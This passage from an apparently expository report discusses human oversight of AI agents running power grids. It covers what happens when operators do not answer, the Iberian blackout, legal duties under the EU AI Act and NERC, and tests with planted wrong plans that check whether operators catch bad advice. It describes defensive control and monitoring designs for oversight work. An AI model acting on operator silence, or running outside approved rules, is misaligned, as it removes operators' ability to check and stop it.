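Operators may fail to respond because they are handling something more urgent, have left the desk, have fallen ill or never received the message. The agent usually cannot tell which. The network company has to decide in advance what happens when nobody responds, and the right choice depends on the plan.

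| If nobody answers | When it is defensible | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The system does nothing | The network stays secure without the plan, or a later chance to decide remains | The best options expire one after another |
| The system calls a colleague | The colleague has time to understand the problem before the last time to decide | The same emergency is keeping the colleague busy |
| The system acts automatically | Waiting would clearly do more harm, and the company has approved this action for this situation | The action is wrong and nobody is watching |

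If nobody answers, doing nothing is reasonable when the plan would only save money, or when an overload is forecast for tomorrow and somebody checks again tonight. It is much harder to defend for the overloaded line in the invented case, because the line would trip at minute 15.

The effect of an unanswered proposal differs among the three kinds of infrastructure. If a railway dispatcher doesn't answer, trains will often wait at signals, which causes delays but is usually safe. Aircraft can't wait in the same way, so if a supervisor doesn't answer a proposal to split a busy sector, the traffic keeps coming to the same controller.

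Calling a colleague works only if the call comes early enough. If the colleague needs five minutes to understand the problem, the system has to call by minute 6 to keep the topology change available. To keep the redispatch available, it would have had to call two minutes before the problem appeared. The colleague also needs the authority to decide. Mussi and colleagues report that operating rules already name a lead operator in advance, for example by region or by escalation to management, so an agent can follow the existing chain of authority.

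Escalation is less reliable during a large disturbance because everyone in the control room is affected at once. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) note in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* that a major disturbance can set off hundreds or even thousands of alarms. The company should test its escalation rules under those conditions.

If the agent acts when nobody answers, it no longer needs the operator's consent and stops only if the operator vetoes the action. The company should say this openly. Operators may also start using silence to approve plans, since it takes no effort. The company could detect this habit by logging how many plans are carried out without an answer.

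The automatic action should come from a short list that people have studied beforehand, even if the agent ranks another plan higher at that moment. The list could include a well-tested topology change with safe stopping points, but not a new sequence of three substation splits, however well it performs in simulation.

### When events outrun everyone

On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed too fast for any of these arrangements to help. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission companies, set up a 49-member panel to carry out the official investigation. The timeline below draws on the panel's briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (ENTSO-E, 2026), and on *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's account of the full report.

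| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power oscillates in two episodes, and operators in Spain and France act to damp it |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages in Spain begin to rise |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, and the grid loses 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts begin to disconnect in several provinces |
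| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, is lost |

The cause was high voltage, not overloaded lines. Many of the power plants were holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which does no useful work but affects voltage. When high voltage made a plant disconnect, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. *A Time-to-Boundary Margin for Transient Stability* (2026) puts the rise at about 0.9 kilovolts a second in the phase that ended at 12:33:16, when the voltage reached 435.4 kilovolts.

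In the Iberian blackout, only 22 seconds passed between the first large disconnection and the loss of synchronism. At 12:32, operators had connected only about 58 percent of the capacity of their shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. According to ENTSO-E's briefing, they could not connect the rest soon enough because manual switching takes processing time. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) cites the final report's finding that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only equipment that adjusts voltage automatically could have limited the rise that quickly.

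A faster adviser would have made little difference at that stage. Even with an assistant as fast as the one Fuxjäger and colleagues describe, the operator would have had to test and confirm the plan in the 19 seconds left. Few people could do that responsibly, especially for a kind of blackout Europe had never seen before.

People had more influence in the half hour before. Operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, so the voltage rose. They had also disconnected some reactors when voltage dipped during the oscillations, and minutes later they needed those reactors back. Each action was reasonable when they took it, but they had too little time to reverse it.

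Albustami and Taha propose a method to check for this danger beforehand. For each possible event or operator action, it calculates whether the voltage at any plant's protection relay would exceed the relay's setting before the voltage controls could respond. It also looks for fast countermeasures. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-node grid that reproduces the Iberian mechanism, the method flagged every event that caused further disconnections within the relays' time window. The check would run in the minutes when a person can still choose what to do, but these simulations don't establish whether it would have worked with the data available in Spain that morning.

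Other failures leave slightly more time. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes how a broken wire took out a 400-kilovolt line, and a couple of minutes later an unexpected fall in generation caused growing overloads. Part of the grid then separated and collapsed. An operator might have started a prepared plan within two minutes, but would hardly have had time to compare new plans or brief a colleague.

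### Approving the rule instead of the action

When there is no time to approve an action, people can still approve in advance the rule that triggers it. Power grids have long done this with remedial action schemes. AEMO's *Draft Remedial Action Scheme Guidelines* (2022), from Australia's energy market operator, define such a scheme as one that responds automatically to a failure in order to prevent outcomes such as cascading outages. For example, if two particular lines trip, the scheme might immediately disconnect a particular power plant because the remaining lines could not carry its output.

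Engineers make the decision earlier, when they choose the scheme's trigger and response. In North America, reliability coordinators, who oversee the grid across a wide area, review each new or functionally modified scheme. NERC's *PRC-012-2* (2023), a reliability standard, requires the scheme's owner to resolve any problems they find and get their approval before putting it into service. FERC, the US energy regulator that approved the standard, says it is meant to ensure that such schemes do not themselves create unintended or unacceptable risks.

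The Iberian blackout shows why that review has to be broad. Automatic systems in Spain and Portugal disconnected customers as designed, but their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency, and the systems could not stop a cascade caused by high voltage. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish network company, also reported that its defence systems activated as planned but could not contain this kind of incident. Albustami and Taha list the disconnection of customers and pumps among the factors that raised the voltage in the final minute.

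Sources differ on how far to automate. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, found that automatic switching of devices such as reactors was not widespread in Spain, which slowed the response to voltage swings. Power Magazine summarises the panel's recommendation as automatic control of shunt reactors. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) gives a more cautious version, in which companies should analyse approaches in detail and consider a common European one where appropriate.

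A fixed rule with one trigger and one response is much easier to approve in advance than a learning agent that can choose among thousands of actions. Retraining such an agent could change its response to any situation, so the company would have to review the new version as a modified scheme. It is more practical for the agent to propose settings for a fixed scheme, such as which plant to disconnect if a line trips in the next hour. The operator then has minutes to approve a response that may later have to happen in a fraction of a second.

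### Taking back manual control

Cassiadoro and colleagues list six conditions for control-room staff to accept a new tool. One is that users must be able to take manual control if the tool malfunctions or doesn't do what they want. When an agent has run part of the grid for hours, a switch labelled "manual" does not meet this condition in practice.

The operator first needs to know what the agent has changed since the last handover, which commands are still under way, which problems it was working on, and the deadline for deciding on each problem. The operator also needs the limits now in force and a list of the routine jobs that have just become manual. Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that control-room tasks have different deadlines and sometimes must follow a fixed order, so a list sorted by urgency is more useful than a log sorted by time.

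How long this takes is uncertain. The best indication in the older literature is the 15 to 30 minutes that Bainbridge's operators allowed themselves before a shift. That was a habit in process plants, not a measurement of emergency takeovers. A good summary on the screen might shorten the time, while loss of skill would lengthen it. Cassiadoro and colleagues add that some high-impact tasks are so rare that a person may never perform them in a career.

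If the lower figure applied to the invented case, the operator would understand the grid just as the line tripped. A sudden handover is therefore a bad response to an emergency. Where possible, the operator should take over one region or one type of action at a time while the agent keeps monitoring and simulating the rest. An agent that detects conditions outside its training should stop acting but keep displaying measurements and any commands in progress, and clearly mark its advice as unreliable. Al-Refai and colleagues suggest status indicators that distinguish normal, degraded, abnormal and unsafe behaviour.

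A company can measure its own handover time in a simulator. The clock should stop when the operator can correctly name the most urgent problem and a workable remedy, not when they press the button for manual control. The slow results matter more than the average, because if most operators need 8 minutes but some need 14, a procedure that allows 10 will fail on some shifts.

### Requirements for interruption

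The company sets the time limits and decides which actions may ever run without an answer.

1. Silencing the agent, refusing a plan, halting a plan and taking the agent out of service shall be separate controls with the effects described above. The tester mutes the agent while a plan is waiting for a veto, and the plan must not go ahead.

2. Every plan shall show its own last time to decide, based on cautious lead times and current measurements. The tester raises the load on a line and lengthens a plant's response time, and checks that the countdowns shorten.

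3. Before approval, the display shall mark the points at which the operator can halt the plan and the steps that cannot be split. The tester halts the plan at every marked point and simulates the loss of each remaining line.

4. A halt shall work within a fixed number of seconds even if the agent has crashed. The tester freezes the agent's software in the middle of a plan and then uses both the normal and the immediate halt.

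5. After a halt, the system shall recalculate the options of finishing, staying and going back. The tester raises demand until the old layout would be overloaded, and the system must no longer offer it as safe.

6. Each type of plan shall have a written default for silence, and the log shall record every use of it. The tester has nobody answer on a quiet night, and then during a simulated storm that also occupies the colleagues next in line.

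7. No automatic rule shall run in a version that the responsible people have not approved. The tester changes one setting and tries to activate the rule, and separately exposes the approved version to a disturbance it was not designed for.

8. Operators shall be able to take over within the time that the company's procedures assume. The tester removes the agent without warning during a difficult period, asks the operator to name the most urgent problem and a remedy, and judges the result by the slowest operators.

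## What do laws and sector rules require?

The European Union's AI Act, a general law rather than a sector rule, imposes duties that resemble most of the five functions. These duties apply only to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and it is not settled whether that includes agents that recommend remedial actions.

The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, according to the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. A deployer uses the system, and in a control room that is the network company. A company that builds its own agent, as TenneT did with GridOptions, can be both.

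### Article 14, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 14* (text as amended to 27 July 2026) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. An approve button would hardly meet that standard if operators could not check a plan before pressing it. Oversight must reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to put in place, and they must suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy.

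The article then lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Operators must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. For a grid agent, that should include knowing that it searches only a shortlist of actions and knowing which effects, such as low voltage, it doesn't calculate. But the clause doesn't require the agent to alert the operator to problems, so a provider might try to comply with a status screen that somebody has to watch.

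Operators must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names and links in particular to systems that make recommendations. This is unusually specific for a law, but Skitka's training experiment showed that awareness is a weak remedy. A provider could therefore satisfy the clause and still leave much of the problem unsolved.

Operators must be able to interpret the output correctly with the tools available. An operator may understand which breakers a plan would open but still be unable to tell whether the plan will work. A separate simulation tool would help, but the clause doesn't mention independent checks.

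Operators must be able to decide, in any situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This lets an operator refuse a plan but doesn't entitle them to see an alternative. Because the right applies case by case, it doesn't clearly allow an operator to ban switching in a substation for a whole shift. The word "reverse" also fits a bank's loan decision better than a switching action, which an operator can't always undo.

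Finally, they must be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that halts it in a safe state. This refers to the AI system, and the article doesn't specify whether the network must be in a safe state too. On a narrow reading, an agent could comply by halting at once, even if that left a substation half switched. A broader reading seems more sensible, because the article's purpose is to protect health and safety, and halting the agent doesn't do that if the grid is about to collapse.

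Article 14 also requires two people to separately confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It does not require a second person to confirm a plan that could black out a city. This gap may matter less than it appears, because a second person made no measurable difference to the errors in Skitka's experiment.

The article contains no time limits. An operator could have every ability it lists, including the authority to override a plan and the training to understand it, but be unable to use them because there are only four seconds to act. The word "effectively" gives a court some basis for objecting to this, but no court can have applied these duties yet because they are not yet in force.

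### What the network company has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to use the system according to the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The support requirement could be the most useful part of the article, because it is hard to argue that one operator handling the agent, the equipment alarms and the telephone during a storm has the necessary support. However, the Act leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and sets no staffing level.

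The company must also ensure that the input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Network companies control nearly all the measurements that a grid agent reads, so this duty would fall largely on them. It would clearly cover an agent that reads hour-old measurements from a failed data link.

If the company has reason to think that the agent may present a risk even when operators follow the instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the responsible authority without undue delay, and suspend use. It must also report serious incidents immediately. Although the article doesn't mention it, a company can safely suspend use only if its operators can still run the grid without the agent. If it lets those skills decline, it may have to choose between breaking the law and relying on staff who no longer know how to run the grid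 by hand.

Companies must keep the logs the system generates for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is short for a power grid. ENTSO-E's expert panel published its final report on the Iberian blackout more than eight months after the event, so a company that deleted its logs after six months could have lost evidence before the investigation ended. The article doesn't specify what a log should contain. A record that somebody pressed "approve" at 4:12 a.m. is of little use unless it shows what was on the screen and how long the operator had to decide.

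Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, employers must tell the affected workers and their representatives. This gives operators a chance to object before the agent is in use, although the Act gives them no veto.

### When the duties start

The Act has been in force since August 2024, but its duties begin in stages. Those for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment entered into force on 27 July.

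The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include electricity supply. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which Annex I covers.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has published in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By then only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on providers' quality management. Article 14 leaves out details that standards would naturally cover, such as how quickly a stop button must work, so providers currently have to guess.

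Agents already in use may be exempt from the duties for much longer. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the Act won't apply to high-risk systems in use before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities must bring such systems into line by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. State-owned network companies will need to find out whether they count as public authorities.

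A company that installed an agent in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without these duties. It is hard to say when the exemption ends for a learning agent. Retraining on a month of new data might not formally change the design, but it can change what the agent recommends in a given situation.

### Is a congestion adviser a safety component?

For electricity, Annex III of the EU AI Act covers only AI systems that providers intend as "safety components" in managing and operating the supply. The same test applies to gas, water, heating, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. An agent that recommends ways to relieve grid congestion might or might not count as a safety component.

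The most detailed guidance is in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for consultation on 19 May 2026. Under the draft, a safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure against dangers that would injure people or damage property, for example by detecting a dangerous situation or by preventing or limiting harm. Systems that only support, inform, organise or optimise are outside the category.

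To count as high-risk, the system must also be used by a company that its government has identified as critical under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at one network company and not at another. A company identified as critical doesn't have to tell the vendor, and can instead require in the purchase contract that the agent comply with the rules.

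The draft's examples for electricity show how fine the line is.

| Use of the AI system | High-risk? | Reason in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | These are critical functions |
| Detecting anomalies for a human operator to check | No | It only enriches the decision |
| Warning the control room of a coming outage | No | It is one precaution among several, and a false warning causes no outage |
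| Forecasting grid imbalances | No | No direct link to potential harm |
| Forecasting demand to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |

The two uses that detect anomalies are nearly the same, but the draft classifies them differently. A company looking for its own software in this list could find support for either classification.

There is a good case that a congestion adviser is covered. It supports decisions about load distribution and grid stability, which the draft treats as critical functions, and unlike an anomaly detector, it proposes what to do. Its plans are meant to prevent physical damage from lines overheating and sagging. The draft's reason for leaving out the warning system doesn't apply to the adviser, because a wrong plan can cause an outage as soon as an operator approves it, while a false warning may not cause one by itself.

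SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, another law firm's analysis, interprets the Commission's guidance to mean that an AI system can be a safety component because of either its purpose or the consequences of its failure. On the second basis, an AI adviser whose mistakes can overload a power line might qualify even if its provider intended it only to cut the cost of redispatch.

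The first argument against is that other safeguards stand between the adviser and any damage. An operator decides on each plan, and protection equipment disconnects an overloaded line whatever the adviser recommends. Under the draft, companies should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. Another argument is that many advisers exist largely to save money, which counts as optimisation.

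The July amendment strengthened this side. In its recitals, the explanatory part of the law, the European Parliament and Council tie a safety function to the purpose the provider intends. They exclude systems that solely provide user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation. This is hard to reconcile with SRD's argument from consequences, although the word "solely" leaves room to include a tool that both saves money and prevents overloads.

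Protection equipment saves the line but not necessarily the supply, which weakens the argument based on it. A harder question is whether a blackout counts as a relevant harm, since the draft concentrates on physical injury and damage. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that a Commission review of 22 May 2026 lists, among the issues to monitor, a proposal to extend the infrastructure category to systems integral to reliability and continuity. This suggests that the category does not already clearly cover them.

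Under the draft, a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring a human in the loop, because a person's involvement doesn't change the system's purpose. Yet the draft excludes the warning system partly because it doesn't act by itself and only gives the operator more options. The general rule and this example are difficult to reconcile, and a final version should explain which prevails.

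Two other ways to avoid high-risk classification look unpromising. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but McCann FitzGerald expect this exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because directly protecting the network goes beyond such tasks. Splitting an agent into a forecaster, a planner and an execution program won't help either, since the draft treats linked components as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together.

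Under the current draft, a day-ahead tool such as GridOptions is probably not high-risk, because other safeguards remain and operators have hours to check its plans. An agent that carries out its own plans to prevent an imminent overload probably is high-risk. A real-time adviser is harder to classify, but the argument for classifying it as high-risk seems stronger, because its errors can lead directly to switching that damages the grid.

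According to the general part of the guidelines, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so they won't settle the question for good. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard nevertheless expects national authorities to follow them. The firm also points out that a provider's marketing counts as evidence of a system's purpose, even if the terms and conditions contain a disclaimer. A vendor that advertises fewer blackouts would therefore struggle to claim that its agent only optimises costs.

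### Railways, air traffic and nuclear plants

Annex III includes road traffic but not railways or aviation. According to the European Commission's draft, AI in those sectors can instead be high-risk under Annex I, which covers products that already have their own EU safety laws. The AI must be such a product or a safety component of one, and those laws must require an independent body to assess the product. Software that merely advises a railway dispatcher could well fall outside both annexes.

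Article 14 doesn't apply directly even to high-risk systems in rail and civil aviation. The Act leaves it to the EU to include the requirements in each sector's own rules. How the rail and aviation authorities write those rules will therefore determine what a dispatcher or an air traffic supervisor can demand of an agent.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in describing how people and AI should share work. Its 2024 concept paper, which is guidance, not law, sets out three levels of AI. Level 1 AI assists a person, for example by helping them select an action. A tool that suggests splitting a busy airspace sector would be level 1. Level 2 is human-AI teaming, which includes cooperation, where the AI carries out assigned tasks to meet the person's goal, and collaboration, where the two work towards a shared goal and adjust the approach together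 as the situation changes. Level 3 is advanced automation. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI.

These levels require more of a designer than a simple division between "human decides" and "machine decides". For instance, a collaborating agent must make its assessment of the situation clear to the person and take account of theirs, which Article 14 does not mention.

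The draft guidelines exclude AI safety components in nuclear energy production from Annex III, although the electrical parts of a nuclear plant could be included. In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published a joint paper on AI that sets out principles but creates no new obligations. The regulators link the scrutiny a system needs to its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. This makes more sense for an AI agent that recommends actions than a yes-or-no test of whether it is a safety component.

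### Grid rules that already apply

Some grid rules already bind network companies, whether or not they use AI. Under the EU's 2017 regulation on running transmission grids, a company that leaves its failure simulations to an AI agent remains responsible for the result.

NERC sets reliability standards for the high-voltage grid that are mandatory in the United States and much of Canada. These standards regulate the control room and its staff. One of them, PER-003, requires companies to fill real-time operating positions with people who hold a NERC certificate. An AI agent can't hold one, so a company could not leave such a position to software.

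Another standard, TOP-001, requires the company that runs a transmission area to keep it reliable by acting itself or instructing others. The company must also ensure that somebody assesses the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes, and it must give its operators the authority to approve planned outages of monitoring and control equipment. By the same principle, operators who depend on an agent for monitoring should probably be asked before anyone takes it offline for an update.

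TOP-010 comes closest to covering the function of calling the operator. It requires a monitor that notifies operators when their alarm-processing software has failed, which FirstEnergy's operators lacked in 2003. The rule covers conventional alarm software, but a company that adds an agent with its own alarms would be wise to monitor the agent for failure in the same way without waiting for NERC to require it.

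The amount of automation also affects which North American rules apply. An agent that acted by itself after a line tripped might count as a remedial action scheme and need NERC's review before use, while one that only made recommendations presumably would not. Companies would face a much stricter check if they let an agent act without the operator's consent, which seems right.

CISA's December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, published with Australia's cyber security centre and other partners, is voluntary. So is the later advice from CISA and its partners on introducing AI agents in stages. Both are useful mainly for limiting what the agent can do, the function that Article 14 covers least.

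| Text | Legal force | Whom it concerns | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding for high-risk systems | Providers | 2 December 2027 for Annex III |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Binding for high-risk systems | Network companies as deployers | 2 December 2027 for Annex III |
| Draft guidelines on classification | Not binding | Providers, companies and authorities | Draft of May 2026 |
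| EU regulation on grid operation | Binding | European transmission companies | Already applies |
| NERC standards | Binding | Grid companies in the US and much of Canada | Already apply |
| Guidance by CISA and partners | Voluntary | Infrastructure companies | December 2025, with later advice on agents |
| EASA concept paper | Guidance | Developers of aviation systems | 2024 |
| Nuclear regulators' joint paper | Principles only | Nuclear developers and operators | September 2024 |

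### The texts against the five functions

A company could comply with Articles 14 and 26 and still give its operators an agent that alerts them too late and offers only one plan. The table shows where the other texts help and what a company must specify itself.

| Function | Articles 14 and 26 demand | Other texts add | Articles 14 and 26 leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | Operators can monitor the agent and detect anomalies | NERC: a warning when alarm software fails | Whether the agent must call at all, how early, and how many needless alarms are acceptable |
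| Inspect | Operators understand the agent's limits and can interpret its output | EU grid regulation: simulation of failures at least every 15 minutes | Independent checks, the effects of each step, and the time available for checking |
| Choose | Operators can disregard or override a plan | EASA: at level 2, a person and an AI that work out a solution together | How many alternatives there are, how much they differ, and what happens if nobody acts |
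| Limit | The company follows the provider's instructions and controls the quality of its data | CISA and partners: restricted access and powers that grow in stages | Whether operators can set limits for a shift, and whether those limits are hard |
| Interrupt | Operators can stop the agent in a safe state, and the company suspends a risky one | NERC: review of automatic schemes before use | How fast the stop works, whether the network is safe afterwards, and what an unanswered plan does |

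## How can one test whether the oversight works?

A network company may build all five functions and still not know whether its operators stop wrong plans. The acceptance rate, the share of the agent's plans that operators approve, is a poor measure of this, although it is the easiest figure to collect.

### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

Suppose three control rooms each receive 2,000 plans and approve 1,900 of them.

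| Control room | Bad plans received | Bad plans approved | Good plans refused | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| B | 100 | 95 | 95 | 95% |
| C | 400 | 320 | 20 | 95% |

The operators in control room A catch every bad plan. Those in B reject one plan in 20 regardless of quality. C has a much worse agent, and its operators let four out of five bad plans through. A manager who sees only the last column can't tell these control rooms apart. A rising acceptance rate could likewise mean that the agent has improved or that the operators have stopped checking.

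### What to measure instead

The company needs both the share of bad plans that operators refuse and the share of good plans that they refuse, because an operator who refused everything would score perfectly on bad plans. Subtracting the second share from the first gives a simple measure of how well operators tell good plans from bad. The difference is 100 percentage points for A, zero for B and about 19 for C (20 percent of bad plans refused, minus 1.25 percent of good ones).

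Someone has to decide which plans were bad, preferably before seeing what the operators did. A workable rule is to count a plan as bad if the information available in the control room at the time showed that it would break a limit. A plan that failed because of an unforeseeable storm would not count as bad, because the operators could only have refused it by guessing.

Decision time is useful only when compared with the time available. If an operator takes four of the five minutes available to decide on a plan, the agent probably alerted them too late. If the operator approves an unfamiliar three-step plan in six seconds with ten minutes left, they can hardly have checked it. The company should also count the plans that expired before anyone decided on them.

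An operator can reject a bad plan for the wrong reason. To check the operator's reasoning, the tester can freeze the simulator after some decisions and ask what problem the plan was meant to solve and what would have gone wrong. Marot and colleagues proposed something similar in 2020, when no standard protocol for testing grid assistants existed. They suggested measuring performance, usability and how much the person had learned, with questions at the end of each task.

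Finally, the company should measure how well operators run the network with the agent switched off. It needs a baseline from before the agent enters service, because the agent may later have affected every operator's skills.

### The formaldehyde-plant experiment

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most detailed trials of AI support in a control-room setting. The trial used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air, and divided 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, into four groups. The first group had a basic alarm list and paper procedures. The second had a system that filtered out less important alarms, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth also had an AI adviser.

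The adviser used a probability model built on the plant's physics to identify the fault and the relevant step of the procedure, and a reinforcement-learning agent to suggest an exact setting for the controls. If that setting fell outside the probability model's range of reasonable values, the screen showed only the range.

Each participant faced three faults. In the two simpler ones, the pressure in a tank fell because its automatic control or its nitrogen supply had failed. In the third, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms and threatened to overheat the reactor. Only a worker on site could repair the fault, so the participant had to keep the reactor under control until the 18th minute.

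| Support added | Simpler faults | Alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm filtering | Fewer alarms in one of the two | Reactor under control for longer, fewer failures, less accurate settings |
| Procedures on screen | Faster response in one of the two | Fewer alarms acknowledged |
| AI adviser | Faster reaction and recovery and fewer alarms in both | More alarms acknowledged |

The adviser helped most when the task was fairly easy. In the alarm flood, where operators would need it most, it made no significant difference to failures, while the much simpler alarm filter did (p = 0.034). The filter result is weak because it was one of 31 tests on the effect of filtering, and one or two would look significant by chance. With only 21 people in each of the last two groups, the experiment could also have missed a real benefit from the adviser.

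*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compared 21 participants who had the adviser with 21 who did not. The group with the adviser was faster on the simpler faults but gave worse answers when the researchers interrupted with questions about the plant. The groups' questionnaire ratings of their own awareness did not differ significantly, so a company that relied on such ratings would have missed the loss of awareness.

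Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, analysed 47 participants from the same experiment and found that plant outcomes were nearly the same with and without the adviser. They reported better overall performance without it, which conflicts with what Mietkiewicz and colleagues found. Abbas and colleagues averaged each person's results over all three faults, which may explain part of the difference.

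A more basic limitation for testing oversight is that the experiment can show whether advice helps people, but not whether they would notice bad advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the suggested settings as optimal and measured participants' performance by how close their settings were to these, so someone who copied every setting without thinking would have scored perfectly.

Eye tracking showed that some participants followed the adviser alone, some relied on the written procedures, and others compared the two. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of 41 participants, found that those with the adviser had smaller pupils (p = 0.003), which the researchers interpret as a lower mental load. Pulse, skin temperature and sweat measurements showed no significant difference. A lower load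 is good if the adviser removed needless work, but the measurements would look the same if people had stopped thinking about the plant.

### Trials in other control rooms

Nuclear researchers have good simulators and sometimes have access to professional operators, but tests of AI advice don't always include those operators. *NuHF Claw* (2026) used a full-scope simulator of a gas-cooled reactor to test an AI agent that supports operators through written procedures. The participants were three graduate students, who carried out reactor shutdown procedures and were rewarded for speed. A test with three people can reveal faults in a design, but it is too small to establish an error rate.

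*A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment with 41 participants, 33 of them licensed operators. They worked in teams of two or three on a simulated steam generator leak while the researchers recorded their eye movements and matched them with the simulator's logs. The experiment was designed to check a model of how well operators understand a situation, not to test an adviser, but it shows that researchers can recruit professionals in useful numbers and measure their awareness during a realistic fault.

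Abbas and colleagues also summarise an older nuclear experiment by Hsieh and colleagues (2012) with 32 graduate students. A tool that helped participants find the right procedure for an abnormal event reduced both errors and decision time by 25 percent. According to Mietkiewicz and colleagues, the study did not measure participants' awareness of the situation.

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to measure power grid experts' trust and workload when a machine-learning assistant helps them study possible failures, and reports insights from one pilot participant. The small air traffic experiment by Borst and colleagues comes closer to testing oversight because it included faulty advice.

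Operators' trust and workload matter, but measuring them does not show whether an operator will stop a wrong plan. In Skitka's study, students underrated their automated aid but still followed its wrong instructions.

### AI4REALNET's evaluation plan

AI4REALNET has the most extensive plan for testing such agents. According to its report on CORDIS, the EU's research database, the plan contains 62 indicators and 12 scenarios for power grids, railways and air traffic. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the testing into two validation campaigns.

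Part of the plan tests the AI alone. Software called a perturbation agent simulates cyberattacks and equipment failures, and the researchers measure how far the AI's performance falls and how well it recovers. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) demonstrates the method on the 14-substation test grid. Under one perturbation agent, the grid agent scored below 30 percent on all three robustness measures, which compare its disturbed and undisturbed performance. The method can also show where on the grid disturbances are most likely to mislead the agent.

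The other part concerns people and includes protocols for workload, trust and user experience on the InteractiveAI platform, and measures of long-term effects and of how people and AI learn from each other. The report, which covers the project up to September 2025, contains no results from operators, and none seem to have appeared since. The project's February 2026 slides for LF Energy still listed the integration of its software components at RTE as planned for that April. The project is still running, so results may follow.

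A network company reading those results should look first for the two refusal rates. High trust and usability scores would show that operators like the system, but they might like it even if it made them careless.

### A test with planted errors

A company can test its own operators before this research is done. In its training simulator, it can mix plans that are known to be wrong with the agent's normal ones and count how many of the wrong plans the operators refuse.

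The engineer first needs a collection of wrong plans. The engineer can write some by hand, such as a plan that overloads a line between two steps, relies on a breaker that is out of service or switches equipment beside a repair crew. Others should be the agent's own mistakes, because real errors may look more convincing than invented ones. Perturbation agents are a good way to find these mistakes. Two experienced operators who won't take part in the test should confirm that each error can be detected in the time available. The test also needs correct plans that look strange, to measure needless refusals, and cases in which the agent misses a problem and recommends nothing.

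Operators should know that the exercise may include faulty advice, but not when or how often. They should also know that the company is testing the system and will not use the results to discipline individuals. Otherwise, the safest strategy for an operator is to refuse anything unusual.

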